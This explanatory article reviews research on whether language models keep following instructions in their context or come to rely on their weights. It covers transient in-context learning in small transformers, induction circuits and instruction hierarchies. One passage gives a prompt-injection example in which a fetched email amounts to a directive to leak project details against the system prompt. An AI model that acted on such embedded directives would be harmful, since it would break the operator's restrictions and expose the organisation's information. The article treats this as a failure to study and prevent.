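# Will language models keep following instructions given in context, or absorb them into their weights?

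## Two sources of behaviour, the prompt and the weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. The model's output depends partly on the context, which is all the text it receives at run time: the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, and usually some instructions from whoever runs the service. It also depends on the weights, which are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers.

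People who deploy these models often steer them through the context, because rewriting a sentence takes seconds and changing the weights takes a training run. This works only while the model keeps using its context, and it may not. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small networks that first learned to take answers from the context and then, with more training, switched to answering from memory. Whether something similar could happen with written instructions in large models depends on how a network uses its context and on what it would mean for a model to "absorb" an instruction.

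### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part adds its result to the vector. The final prediction is therefore the sum of many small contributions.

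Attention is the part that reads the context. For the current token the network computes a query vector q. For every token so far it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output is an average of the values, in which each value gets a share sᵢ according to how well its key fits the query:

output = Σᵢ sᵢ vᵢ, with sᵢ proportional to exp(kᵢ · q / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the shares add up to one. If an email introduces a new colleague as Petra Lindqvist, the query at a later "Petra" can match the earlier mention and retrieve "Lindqvist".

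The feed-forward part looks at one position only. It takes the vector x at that position and computes

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where f, in the simplest version, replaces negative numbers with zero. This has almost the same form as attention: compare the input with some keys, then add up the matching values. But here the keys and values are themselves weights, so they are the same for every text the model will ever read. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, describe attention on this basis as a short-term memory, which the program discards once the answer is complete, and the feed-forward layers as a long-term one, which training writes and which normally does not change afterwards. Petra Lindqvist's surname has to come from the context. A film star's surname can come from the feed-forward layers.

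The evidence that these layers store associations goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In it, Geva, Schuster and colleagues noted that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students what the passages had in common. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as phrases ending in a range of times or text about television shows. But a layer's prediction usually doesn't come from a single memory. A typical input activates hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it.

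More recent work broadly agrees. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, assume that factual knowledge resides in the feed-forward layers and explain how it fits there so compactly. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared the effects of disabling each part and found the strongest factual signal in the feed-forward layers, but also found one in attention. The evidence supports calling the feed-forward layers a main store of factual knowledge, but not the only one.

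Attention also has its own weights. The network computes queries, keys and values by multiplying each vector by matrices learned in training, so training determines how the model selects information from its context and how it uses that information.

During training, the model reads a text and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The training loss is the average of −log p, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss depends only on p, so it doesn't distinguish between a correct token copied from the context and one recalled from the weights.

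Developers first train a model on a vast body of general text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies turn a pretrained "base" model into an assistant through several rounds of this further training, together known as post-training.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

In-context learning (ICL) means using information in the context to do a task, without changing the weights. Suppose a prompt labels a dog 1 and a cat 2, then shows another dog and leaves the label blank. Nothing in ordinary text ties dogs to the number 1, so a model that fills in "1" has taken the answer from the prompt. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations that training has stored in the weights, as when a prompt asks only for the capital of France. The difference matters even when both kinds of learning give the right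 answer, because the model may generalize differently to new cases depending on which it used. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports such a difference.

Earlier researchers had built networks specially for learning from a few examples. In-context learning (ICL) became prominent with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it tasks purely as text, often with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, without updating its weights. On CoQA, a reading test where the answer is in a passage in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with them (on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer). On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test it took without reference text, examples raised its accuracy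 from 64.3% to 71.2%.

The TriviaQA result depends on both the prompt and the weights. Worked examples can show what sort of answer to give, but the answer to a new question has to come from the weights. Translation is similar. A prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci" makes the task clear, but the French for "goodbye" comes from training. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised tasks it had already seen in training. *Breaking through the learning plateaus of in-context learning in Transformer* (2023) equates IWL with ordinary supervised learning, which uses the weights alone, and describes ICL as using both the weights and the context.

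It is often hard to tell from a correct answer whether it came from the prompt or the weights, so researchers make the two disagree. In a flip test, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, it labels a dog 2 after a thousand training examples labelled it 1. The answer then shows which source the model followed.

### Examples, facts and instructions

Brown and colleagues introduced the term "in-context learning" to describe how GPT-3 used both demonstrations and instructions. Later usage is broader and covers at least three abilities that a model could in principle keep or lose separately.

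A model can use its prompt in three ways. It can learn a mapping from examples, as with the dog and cat labels. It can take a fact from the prompt, as when an email gives Thursday as the day of the meeting and the model answers "Thursday". It can also follow a written instruction, such as "answer only in French".

A model can understand an instruction in a text without following it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates the two formally, giving every message a data component (content to process) and an instruction component (behaviour it calls for). In its example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the model then fetches an email. The same email can be only content in one conversation and amount to a directive to share those details in another. A good assistant has to understand the email in both cases and must not act on the directive,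 but even perfect understanding doesn't guarantee that it won't.

Examples and instructions also seem to work through different mechanisms. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, once through worked examples and once through short instructions. An attention layer consists of several "heads" that each do their own matching. For each head, the researchers recorded its average output on prompts where the model succeeded, inserted that output into a prompt stripped of useful information, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They then added together the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effect to get a "function vector" for the task. Adding a vector taken from instructions to a model that had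 no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

But they came mostly from different heads. Examples and instructions shared 7 of their top 20 heads in two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter versions. The models were small and the tasks easy, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that another method might find a common representation that theirs missed. Still, what happens to one ability may not happen to the other.

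Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) observe in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that most theoretical and mechanistic work concerns learning an input–output function from a few labelled examples. This makes the results hard to apply to the practical worry, which is about instructions. Learning from examples and following instructions may well be related, but the connection needs its own evidence.

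### Where obedience comes from

The most important instructions in practice are system prompts, which a developer places before the conversation and intends to outrank the user's requests. According to *System prompts*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the system prompt in Anthropic's own apps supplies the current date, encourages habits such as a standard format for code, and changes from time to time. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a model should refuse a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi because the system prompt forbids copyrighted content.

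The attention formula doesn't give a system prompt this authority. The prompt arrives as tokens, like everything else in the context, and the model has to learn to treat them differently. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared two ways of getting a model to put system messages first: writing the ranking into the system message itself, and training the model on examples of the ranking at work. Training made the model much more robust, and adding the written ranking sometimes helped a little more. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), models can still give too much weight to a user's request and let it override the system's constraint.

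The more basic ability to follow instructions has a similar origin. Base models can do it to some degree, as Lampinen and colleagues note, so part of the ability comes from pretraining, and post-training adds a good deal. Davidson and colleagues examined OLMo 2, a model family whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Function vectors derived from examples worked in every version, while function vectors derived from instructions became more effective after fine-tuning on sample answers, and again after fine-tuning on people's preferences between answers.

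A gain in influence for either the prompt or the weights therefore need not be a loss for the other. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) make the general point that a model acquires its capacity for in-context learning through in-weights learning. The disposition to obey a prompt is stored in the weights, and more training can strengthen it, weaken it or leave it unchanged, so the important question about any training run is whether it preserves that disposition.

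### Three meanings of "absorbed"

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with the system prompt "answer only in French" and later trains the model further on its own French answers. If someone then reports that the model has absorbed the prompt, they could mean that it now answers in French without the prompt (unprompted behaviour). They could also mean that the prompt is redundant, so deleting it changes nothing, but the model would still follow a different prompt. Or they could mean that the model no longer follows a different prompt (loss of steering). We can distinguish these cases by prompting the model to "answer only in German".

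| What has happened | No system prompt | "Answer only in French" | "Answer only in German" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | The user's language | French | German |
| Unprompted behaviour | French, at least often | French | Unknown |
| Redundant prompt | French | French | German |
| Loss of steering | French | French | French |

Fine-tuning can easily make a model behave in ways its prompt doesn't ask for. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. Given unrelated requests and no instruction about language, the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to the Spanish examples, the new model reliably answered in French when tested without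 that prompt. Adding a system prompt to the French examples instead produced a model that answered in Spanish.

In this experiment, the prompt seems to have kept the behaviour out of the model's unprompted answers. This counts against the simple idea that a model absorbs into its weights whatever it does under a prompt during training. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. Developers who want the behaviour without the prompt use context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one.

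A redundant prompt is usually harmless, and often the redundancy is intended. Anthropic uses a long statement of values in training, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that this statement directly shapes how the model behaves. A behaviour trained into the weights can still be changed later by a prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the document that sets out how its models should behave, describes a large set of "defaults", such as tone and style, that apply until a developer or user asks for something else. A model that speaks French by default and switches to German on request works the same way.

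Only the last row of the table shows a loss of steering, and even that isn't always a problem, because some behaviour is supposed to resist prompts. OpenAI, for example, has hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither users nor developers can override. It is a problem when a model stops responding to instructions it was meant to follow.

The literature does not always distinguish these cases. Ku and colleagues write in one place of training that makes the prompt "redundant" and in another of a model that has become "insensitive" to the cues in its context. Deleting the French prompt doesn't show which has happened, because the model answers in French either way. Replacing it with the German prompt does, and this is a flip test for instructions. The result will often be a matter of degree, with the model answering most questions in German but some in French. Context reliance is the rate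 at which a model follows its context when the context conflicts with what its weights store.

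## How in-context learning appeared and then faded in small transformers

How much a model relies on its context can change during training. To observe this change, Singh and colleagues needed a task that a network could solve equally well from its context or from its weights, and a separate test for each strategy. They adapted the task and the tests from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), who had used them in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* to find out what kinds of training data produce in-context learning (ICL). Stephanie Chan, Aaditya Singh and Felix Hill worked on both papers.

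### The task and the tests

The network is trained to label images of handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The main experiment used 1,600 of these characters. Each character keeps the same number as its label throughout training. Every training sequence contains eight images with their labels, then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network has to predict.

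Three of the eight labelled images show the same character as the query, usually in different handwriting. Three more show a second character, so the network can't succeed just by repeating the most common label. The remaining two fill up the sequence.

Suppose character X has label 23 and character Y has label 24. The table gives one example of a training sequence and one of each test.

| Sequence | The eight labelled images | Query | Answer from the context | Answer from the weights |
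|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Y 24, X 23, C 2, X 23, Y 24, Y 24, D 3, X 23 | X | 23 | 23 |
| ICL test | Y 1, Y 1, X 0, Y 1, X 0, X 0, Y 1, X 0 | X | 0 | 23 |
| IWL test | A 0, C 2, F 5, B 1, Y 24, D 3, H 7, G 6 | X | None | 23 |

In the training sequence, the network can find the other Xs and copy their label, which is in-context learning (ICL). It can also ignore them and recall that X is always 23, which is in-weights learning (IWL). Both methods give 23, so accuracy on the training task doesn't favour either one.

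For the ICL test, the researchers gave the two characters new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence. They checked only whether the network rated 0 or 1 as more likely. A network that has learned the label 23 for X and ignores the context has no basis for choosing between 0 and 1, so it scores about 50%, the same as guessing.

In the IWL test the labels are the same as in training, but none of the eight images matches the query, so the network can't copy the right label and has to remember it. A random guess would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

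### The rise and the decline

The network was a transformer with 12 layers and an embedding width of 64, meaning that the vector passed between layers held 64 numbers. In Meta's LLaMA language models, released the same year, that vector holds between 4,096 and 8,192. Singh and colleagues trained the network for up to 50 million steps, with 32 sequences in each, and ran every experiment twice from different random starting weights.

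ICL appeared first. Accuracy on the ICL test rose well above 50%, peaked, and then slowly fell for the rest of the run. Accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly over the same period. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the network was still improving on the objective it was trained to optimise.

The loss could keep falling even after the network labelled the training sequences perfectly, because it also falls as the network becomes more confident in a correct label.

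The network did not memorise whole sequences, because almost no sequence appeared twice in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that there are about 1.9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences, and a full run of 50 million steps uses only 1.6 billion. But each of the 1,600 characters came up as the query about a million times, which is often enough for the network to learn its label.

The low scores on the IWL test probably understate how much the network had memorised. In training, the query's character always appeared among the eight labelled images. In the IWL test it never does, so the test sequences are unlike any in training. In a side experiment, the researchers replaced one label in the context with the correct one, but attached it to the wrong character. The context still didn't show which label belonged to the query's character, yet networks did better than on the plain IWL test and began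 improving sooner. They seem to have used what they had memorised to choose among the labels in the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) later studied this mixed strategy under the name context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

### Why the earlier experiments missed it

Chan and colleagues had trained on the same kind of data and saw no decline in ICL in this setting, but they stopped at about 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues trained for up to a hundred times as long, and in their runs ICL had not yet peaked at 500,000 steps.

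In the earlier paper, Chan and colleagues had already noticed that when some training sequences had no image matching the query, networks could start out favouring ICL and then drift towards IWL. That drift is easy to explain, because a network that only copies from the context fails on those sequences and has to memorise to get them right. In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, a matching image is always there, so the network could have kept copying with perfect accuracy. The result was surprising because the network lost the ability anyway.

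A different team, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), has since repeated the experiment in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained a network on 1,613 Omniglot characters for 40 million steps, with four random starts, and tested ICL on ten characters it had never seen. ICL again rose early and then gradually declined as IWL improved. The basic effect looks solid, given the two starts in the original, the four in the repeat, and all the variations described below.

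Kapl and colleagues also trained networks on sequences whose labels changed every time, so there was nothing to memorise. All of these networks reached nearly 100% on the ICL test within a million steps. That run is too short to rule out a later decline, though it's hard to see what other strategy such a network could switch to.

### Depth, width and competition for space

Singh and colleagues found that adding layers did not consistently help networks keep both abilities. A network with 18 layers reached a lower ICL peak than one with 12, and ICL declined at roughly the same rate whatever the depth. In Kapl and colleagues' repeat, extra depth may even have hurt. They expanded a four-layer network to 12 layers during training by duplicating layers. It kept more ICL than a network that had 12 layers from the start, and performed about the same as one that stayed at four.

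In the original experiments, wider networks reached higher peaks of ICL and lost it more slowly. Width here is the length of the vector that all the layers share. A network that is both matching images and recalling labels has to fit both kinds of information into the same 64 numbers. If the two compete for space, a longer vector should reduce the competition.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether wider networks are simply better at ICL, with no competition involved. They trained networks of different widths on data that only ICL could solve, and others on data that only IWL could solve. Extra width consistently improved IWL but did not consistently improve ICL. So in the mixed task, extra width probably helped ICL by giving it more room alongside IWL. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not observe the two processes interfering with each other in these runs, and they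 present the explanation as preliminary.

### A step towards language

These results could be peculiar to handwritten characters, so Singh and colleagues tried something a little closer to language. They replaced the images with token embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent its input tokens. They took the embeddings from four sizes of LLaMA and sorted them by similarity into 3,200 groups of five. One group contained the tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and Espagne. Each group replaced a character and had a fixed number as its label.

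They built eight such datasets, two from each LLaMA model. ICL was harder to obtain here, and from one random start it never appeared. Whenever it did appear, it later declined, and it peaked lower and faded faster than with the images. It may have faded faster because the dataset was smaller, with 16,000 different items to label against 32,000 images in the main experiment.

This shows that the effect doesn't depend on images. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because only the input vectors came from LLaMA, and the network being trained was still a small one doing a labelling task.

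### The same pattern in other tasks

Other researchers have found a similar rise and fall in quite different tasks. In most of their experiments, the network trains on a fixed collection of tasks, and each sequence contains examples from one of them. The researchers then test it on tasks outside the collection, which it can solve only by working out the rule from the examples in its context.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained transformers on linear regression in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees inputs x with their outputs, w · x plus noise, and has to predict the output for a new x. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, it first became as good on new tasks as on familiar ones, matching ridge regression, a standard statistical method for estimating w from the examples. Then it got worse on new tasks while staying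 good on familiar ones. Panwar and colleagues call this decline "forgetting". With fewer training tasks, the network never fully learned to handle new ones, and with 4,096 or more, it learned to handle them and kept that ability.

Panwar and colleagues saw no forgetting in those last networks within 500,000 training steps, about where Chan and colleagues had stopped, but it might have appeared with longer training.

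In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network sees pairs x and y with the result of ax + by, wrapped at 29, and has to work out the rule without being told a or b. With 256 training tasks, a six-layer transformer's accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell. A four-layer one could still handle new tasks at the end of training, and a two-layer one never learned to. The researchers conclude that developers would have to stop training the deeper models early to keep the skill.

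In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which jump between a few states with fixed probabilities. A network can estimate the probabilities from the jumps in the context, or it can find the training chain that fits best and use its probabilities. With 128 training chains, the network's error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 training steps and later rose again, but its error on the training chains did not rise.

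Park and colleagues' results on width conflict with those of Singh and colleagues. When Park and colleagues made the vector four times as long, from 64 numbers to 256, the network needed 16 times as many training chains before it would estimate the probabilities from context. They attribute this to a wider network memorising the training chains faster, which leaves the context-based method less chance to develop. Both results could be right, since width also improved memorisation in Singh and colleagues' IWL-only runs. Extra width may help ICL survive alongside memorised answers in one task but help memorised answers displace it in another. Either way, developers can't count on a wider model to preserve ICL.

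Several other sightings add to the range:

- *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) returned to Omniglot with only two labelled images in the context. ICL appeared for the rarer characters and faded as the amount of training data grew.
- *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) got the effect from a single attention layer followed by a feed-forward part. With two sets of labelling rules the network memorised at once, with 4 to 16 sets ICL appeared and faded, and with 512 or more it lasted much better. This study is less independent than the others, because it used modified code from Singh and colleagues' group.
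- Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found it without a transformer. They applied kernel regression, an older method that makes predictions by comparing a new input with its training examples, to a version of the linear regression task. According to their theory, which agreed with experiments on up to 50,000 training sequences, the method first becomes good at new tasks and then gets worse at them as the training data grow.

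"Losing ICL" means slightly different things across these experiments. A network that has memorised 256 arithmetic rules still needs its context to tell which rule applies, so, as He and colleagues point out, it is learning from context both before and after the change. It loses the ability to use rules it hasn't memorised. This is a narrower failure than ignoring the context altogether, and it would be easy to miss because the network still responds correctly to every context of a familiar kind.

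### How far this is from a chatbot

None of these experiments trained a large language model to see whether it would lose ICL, which Singh and colleagues describe as perhaps the most significant limitation of their work. The networks only labelled characters or continued number patterns, and never received an instruction.

The training data were also unusual, because in the Omniglot task the answer in the context is always one that the weights could supply. Ordinary text often depends on information that only the context provides, such as the surname of a new colleague in an email. A closer match would be the company with the French-speaking chatbot, if it kept its system prompt in place during fine-tuning, because the prompt and the weights would then always agree. But a pretrained language model starts with a lot of practice at using context, while the Omniglot networks started with none.

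The evidence from language models is mixed. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that language models first learn to handle tokens they have never seen, using only the surrounding structure, and then lose this ability. This is a case of transience, though in a specialised skill. Kapl and colleagues tested more ordinary tasks, tracking language models with up to 3 billion parameters during training. They gave the models ten worked examples of each of 19 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a capital, and scores improved as training went on.

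### Would anyone notice?

Singh and colleagues worried that a model might lose ICL without its developers realising, because in their experiments ICL declined slowly while the training loss, the number developers watch most closely, kept improving throughout. Companies at the time had also begun to "overtrain" small models, training them on far more text than would make the best use of a given computing budget, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. If ICL does fade with long training, these models are the most at risk.

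Singh and colleagues also saw reasons to be less worried about language models. Natural language has a huge number of rare words, which delayed the decline in their experiments, and a common training penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Developers also tend to check their models on tasks that need ICL. The researchers recommend that cautious developers run these checks throughout training and stop early if the scores begin to drop.

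However, whether in-context learning appears to fade can depend on the test. In another side experiment, the researchers swapped the labels of X and Y in the context, so that X was labelled 24 there but had always been labelled 23 in training. This flip test is harder than the standard ICL test because the network has to use the label in the context instead of the one it has memorised. Networks trained on 1,600 characters followed the context less than half the time, even at their best. Networks trained on 12,800 characters, which the researchers made by rotating and mirroring the originals, followed it more than half the time and then began to lose the ability, while the standard test showed no decline over the same period.

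A test can also wrongly suggest that ICL has faded. Besides the 19 tasks, Kapl and colleagues used a popular measure of ICL that compares how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. The gap shrank during training in all of their language models, mostly because the models became better at predicting the early tokens, where there is little context to use.

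## What replaces in-context learning inside the network

Accuracy tests show that in-context learning (ICL) fades, but they don't show what the network does instead. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Aaditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues examined the inside of a small network. They found that at the end of training it still depended on its context rather than relying on memorised labels alone, but it used the context in a different way.

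### A network small enough to take apart

The new network had two layers, compared with 12 in the 2023 experiments. It had eight attention heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. Its sequences were also shorter, with two labelled images followed by a query that always showed the same character as one of them. The researchers trained it on the enlarged set of 12,800 Omniglot characters, again with one fixed label each.

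ICL appeared and faded here as well. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network used both ICL and a second strategy, relying increasingly on the second. Other random starting weights changed the timing but not the pattern.

Leaving out the feed-forward layers makes the network much easier to analyse but less like a language model. Without those layers to store associations, the network had to keep nearly everything it memorised in its attention layers.

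### The induction circuit

To complete "Petra" with "Lindqvist" from an earlier email, a network has to find the earlier "Petra" and copy the word after it. An induction circuit performs these two steps with two attention heads in successive layers. Researchers first identified this circuit in large language models.

Suppose the context shows character X with the label 24 and character Y with the label 25, and the query is another X.

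1. In the first layer, a head at each label attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the label's vector. The vector at 24 now records that X came before it.
2. In the second layer, a head at the query looks for a vector that records a preceding X. It finds the one at 24 and copies that label to the output.

If the context pairs X with 0, the vector at 0 will record the preceding X, and the circuit will output 0 even if X had the label 24 in training.

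### Telling the strategies apart

The second strategy is context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the network uses what it has memorised to pick one of the labels in its context. The researchers used four tests to distinguish CIWL from ICL and from pure in-weights learning (IWL). In the table, training has always paired X with 24 and Y with 25, and A and B are other characters.

| Sequence | Context | Query | ICL | CIWL | Pure IWL |
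|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | X | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | Guess | 24 |
| CIWL test | A 24, B 7 | X | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| IWL test | A 3, B 7 | X | Guess | Guess | 24 |

In the flip test, the context gives X the label 25 and Y the label 24. An induction circuit finds the earlier X and copies 25. A network using CIWL has memorised 24 as the label for X, so it finds the 24 beside Y and answers 24. It copies 24 from the context but does not use the context's pairing of X with 25.

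On every test except the IWL test, the researchers compared only the two labels in the context, so guessing scores 50%. A score of 100% on the flip test means ICL determines the network's answers, and 0% means CIWL does.

By the end of training, the flip score had fallen to zero and accuracy on the CIWL test was 98.7%. Pure memorisation would produce the same two results, so the IWL test is needed to tell whether the network was relying on memorisation alone. Even after 16 times as much training, the network named the right label on that test only 0.08% of the time (guessing would give 0.008%). For example, if the label for X was 24, the network could almost always produce it when 24 appeared somewhere in the context, but almost never otherwise.

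The network did store a little label information in its weights that it could use without the context. With every attention head disabled, so that it couldn't read the context, it still ranked the right label above a wrong one 62.5% of the time. But removing the direct route that bypasses the heads, while leaving the heads in place, lowered accuracy on the CIWL test by only about two percentage points.

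When the researchers added feed-forward layers, the main experiment gave similar results, but networks trained on fewer characters and fewer drawings showed much more pure IWL. A model with feed-forward layers may therefore end up with a strategy other than CIWL.

### One layer changes and the other stays

In the final network, the second-layer heads attend from the query to the label it was paired with in training, regardless of which image now precedes that label in the context, and copy the label to the output. To test the copying, the researchers left one second-layer head active at a time and forced its attention towards the right or the wrong label. The network's answer followed the forced attention almost perfectly.

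During the ICL period, some first-layer heads attended from each label to the preceding image. Later they attended from each label to itself, so the label's vector no longer recorded which image came before it. The researchers believe, but could not confirm directly, that the first layer now converts each label into something like a typical drawing of its character. The vector at 24 would then resemble X because training paired the two.

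If this account is right, under both strategies the second layer finds the label whose vector matches the query and copies that label. Under ICL, the vector at 24 matches because an X is next to 24, and under CIWL it matches because the weights associate 24 with X.

The researchers then removed the first layer's contributions one at a time and measured accuracy on the CIWL test.

| Contribution removed from the first layer | Accuracy |
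|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
| Contribution to the second layer's queries | 95.4% |
| Contribution to the second layer's values | 59.3% |
| Contribution to the second layer's keys | 57.5% |

The second layer's query vector comes from the image the network has to label, while the keys and values that matter come from the labels in the context. The first layer therefore matters because of how it processes the labels. Without that processing, the network does little better than guessing.

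This reliance on the first layer is odd, because CIWL doesn't need two layers. The researchers trained a one-layer network that learned it just as well. The reliance makes more sense if CIWL and ICL share machinery.

To test for sharing, the researchers combined the network's two layers from different checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They first joined the second layer from the end of training to the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. Except at the very start of training, these combined networks behaved like the originals, with ICL rising and then falling. The final second layer could still perform ICL when paired with the right first layer.

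Then they did the reverse, fixing the first half at one checkpoint and taking the second half from later ones. The network's behaviour stopped changing from that checkpoint on. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the switch from ICL to CIWL happens in the first half of this network, though the detailed analysis comes mainly from a single training run.

The eight heads in the second layer share all 12,800 associations, so it is hard to tell where the network stores any one of them. The heads look alike on average but behave differently on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improves its answers when it works alone, but often makes the whole network perform worse. The researchers suggest that the heads store the associations in overlapping form, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

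### Why the losing strategy appears at all

If training ends in CIWL, it isn't obvious why ICL should appear first. The network does not have to pass through ICL to reach CIWL. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, which blocks the induction circuit, CIWL still developed on almost the same schedule.

ICL doesn't depend on the random starting weights happening to contain most of an induction circuit. The researchers identified the three first-layer heads that contributed to ICL in the main run, then retrained from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. ICL still appeared, though slightly later, and faded a little more slowly.

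Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues instead give three conditions for ICL to appear. It has to reduce the training loss, which it does because the context always contains the answer. It has to share parts with CIWL, so that progress on one helps the other. And it has to develop faster than CIWL.

They tested the sharing by training on data that only ICL can solve, where the labels change in every sequence. Learning stalled for a long time, even though nothing competed with ICL. When the researchers gave the network the second layer as it was at the end of the standard run, ICL developed quickly. Learning seems to have stalled because an induction circuit is useless until both of its halves work, and there was no CIWL to help train the second half. Kapl and colleagues' larger networks did learn ICL from data of this kind, so CIWL may affect how fast ICL develops more than whether it develops at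 all.

That experiment has a weakness, because the standard run's ICL period could have shaped its second layer. So the researchers trained a new network on data that only CIWL can solve and took its second layer at various points in training. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences allowed ICL to develop, but earlier and later ones did not. A second layer that has never taken part in ICL can therefore support it, but only before the layer becomes too specialised.

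How quickly the network learns each strategy also matters. The researchers took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training on the standard data, which either strategy can solve. ICL appeared and then faded as usual when they started from early checkpoints, but it never appeared when they started from later ones, where CIWL was complete. Once the network had a working memorised strategy, training on data that allowed it to learn from context did not make it do so.

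"Coopetition" in the title is a business term for cooperation between rivals. Here, the two strategies share the second layer and compete over what the first layer does.

### A toy model of the race

The researchers reduced this account to a problem with four vectors. Vector a stands for the first-layer part that ICL needs, d for the first-layer part that CIWL needs, and b and c for the shared parts. An asterisk marks the correct value of each vector. Training adjusts a, b, c and d to minimise

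L = (‖a∗⊗b∗⊗c∗ − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d∗⊗b∗⊗c∗ − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖ ‖² sums the squares of the results. Because the vectors are multiplied together, a mechanism works only when all three of its parts are present.

- The bracket is the error of ICL plus a constant, μ₁.
- The factor after it is the error of CIWL. Since the two are multiplied, improving either mechanism reduces the loss.
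- The last term is the competition. It is zero only when a or d is zero, and α sets its strength.

The constant μ₁ determines which mechanism remains at the end of training. If ICL is perfect and d is still zero, the bracket equals μ₁ and some loss remains, so training keeps moving d toward its correct value. If CIWL is perfect, the product is zero regardless of ICL, and shrinking a to zero also removes the competition term. The loss is therefore lowest when b, c and d have their correct values and a is zero.

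In the main run, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160. Longer vectors take longer to learn, so this gave ICL a head start. Both μ₁ and α were 0.1. ICL's error dropped quickly, then rose again as d developed and the vector a shrank back to zero. Most of the 12 random starts gave this pattern, though in some the vectors made no progress during the simulation.

In the same run, CIWL briefly got slightly worse when ICL was almost complete, then improved again. The researchers had not been looking for this, but when they went back to the real transformer's loss curves, they found a similar dip.

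That match is encouraging, but the model was built to reproduce the rise and fall. It assumes through μ₁ that CIWL is better in the long run but doesn't explain why.

### A prediction that worked

The toy model led to a new experiment. When μ₁ is zero, neither mechanism has a long-run advantage, and the one learned faster stays permanently. The real network already learned ICL faster than CIWL, so ICL should persist if the training data made it work as well as CIWL.

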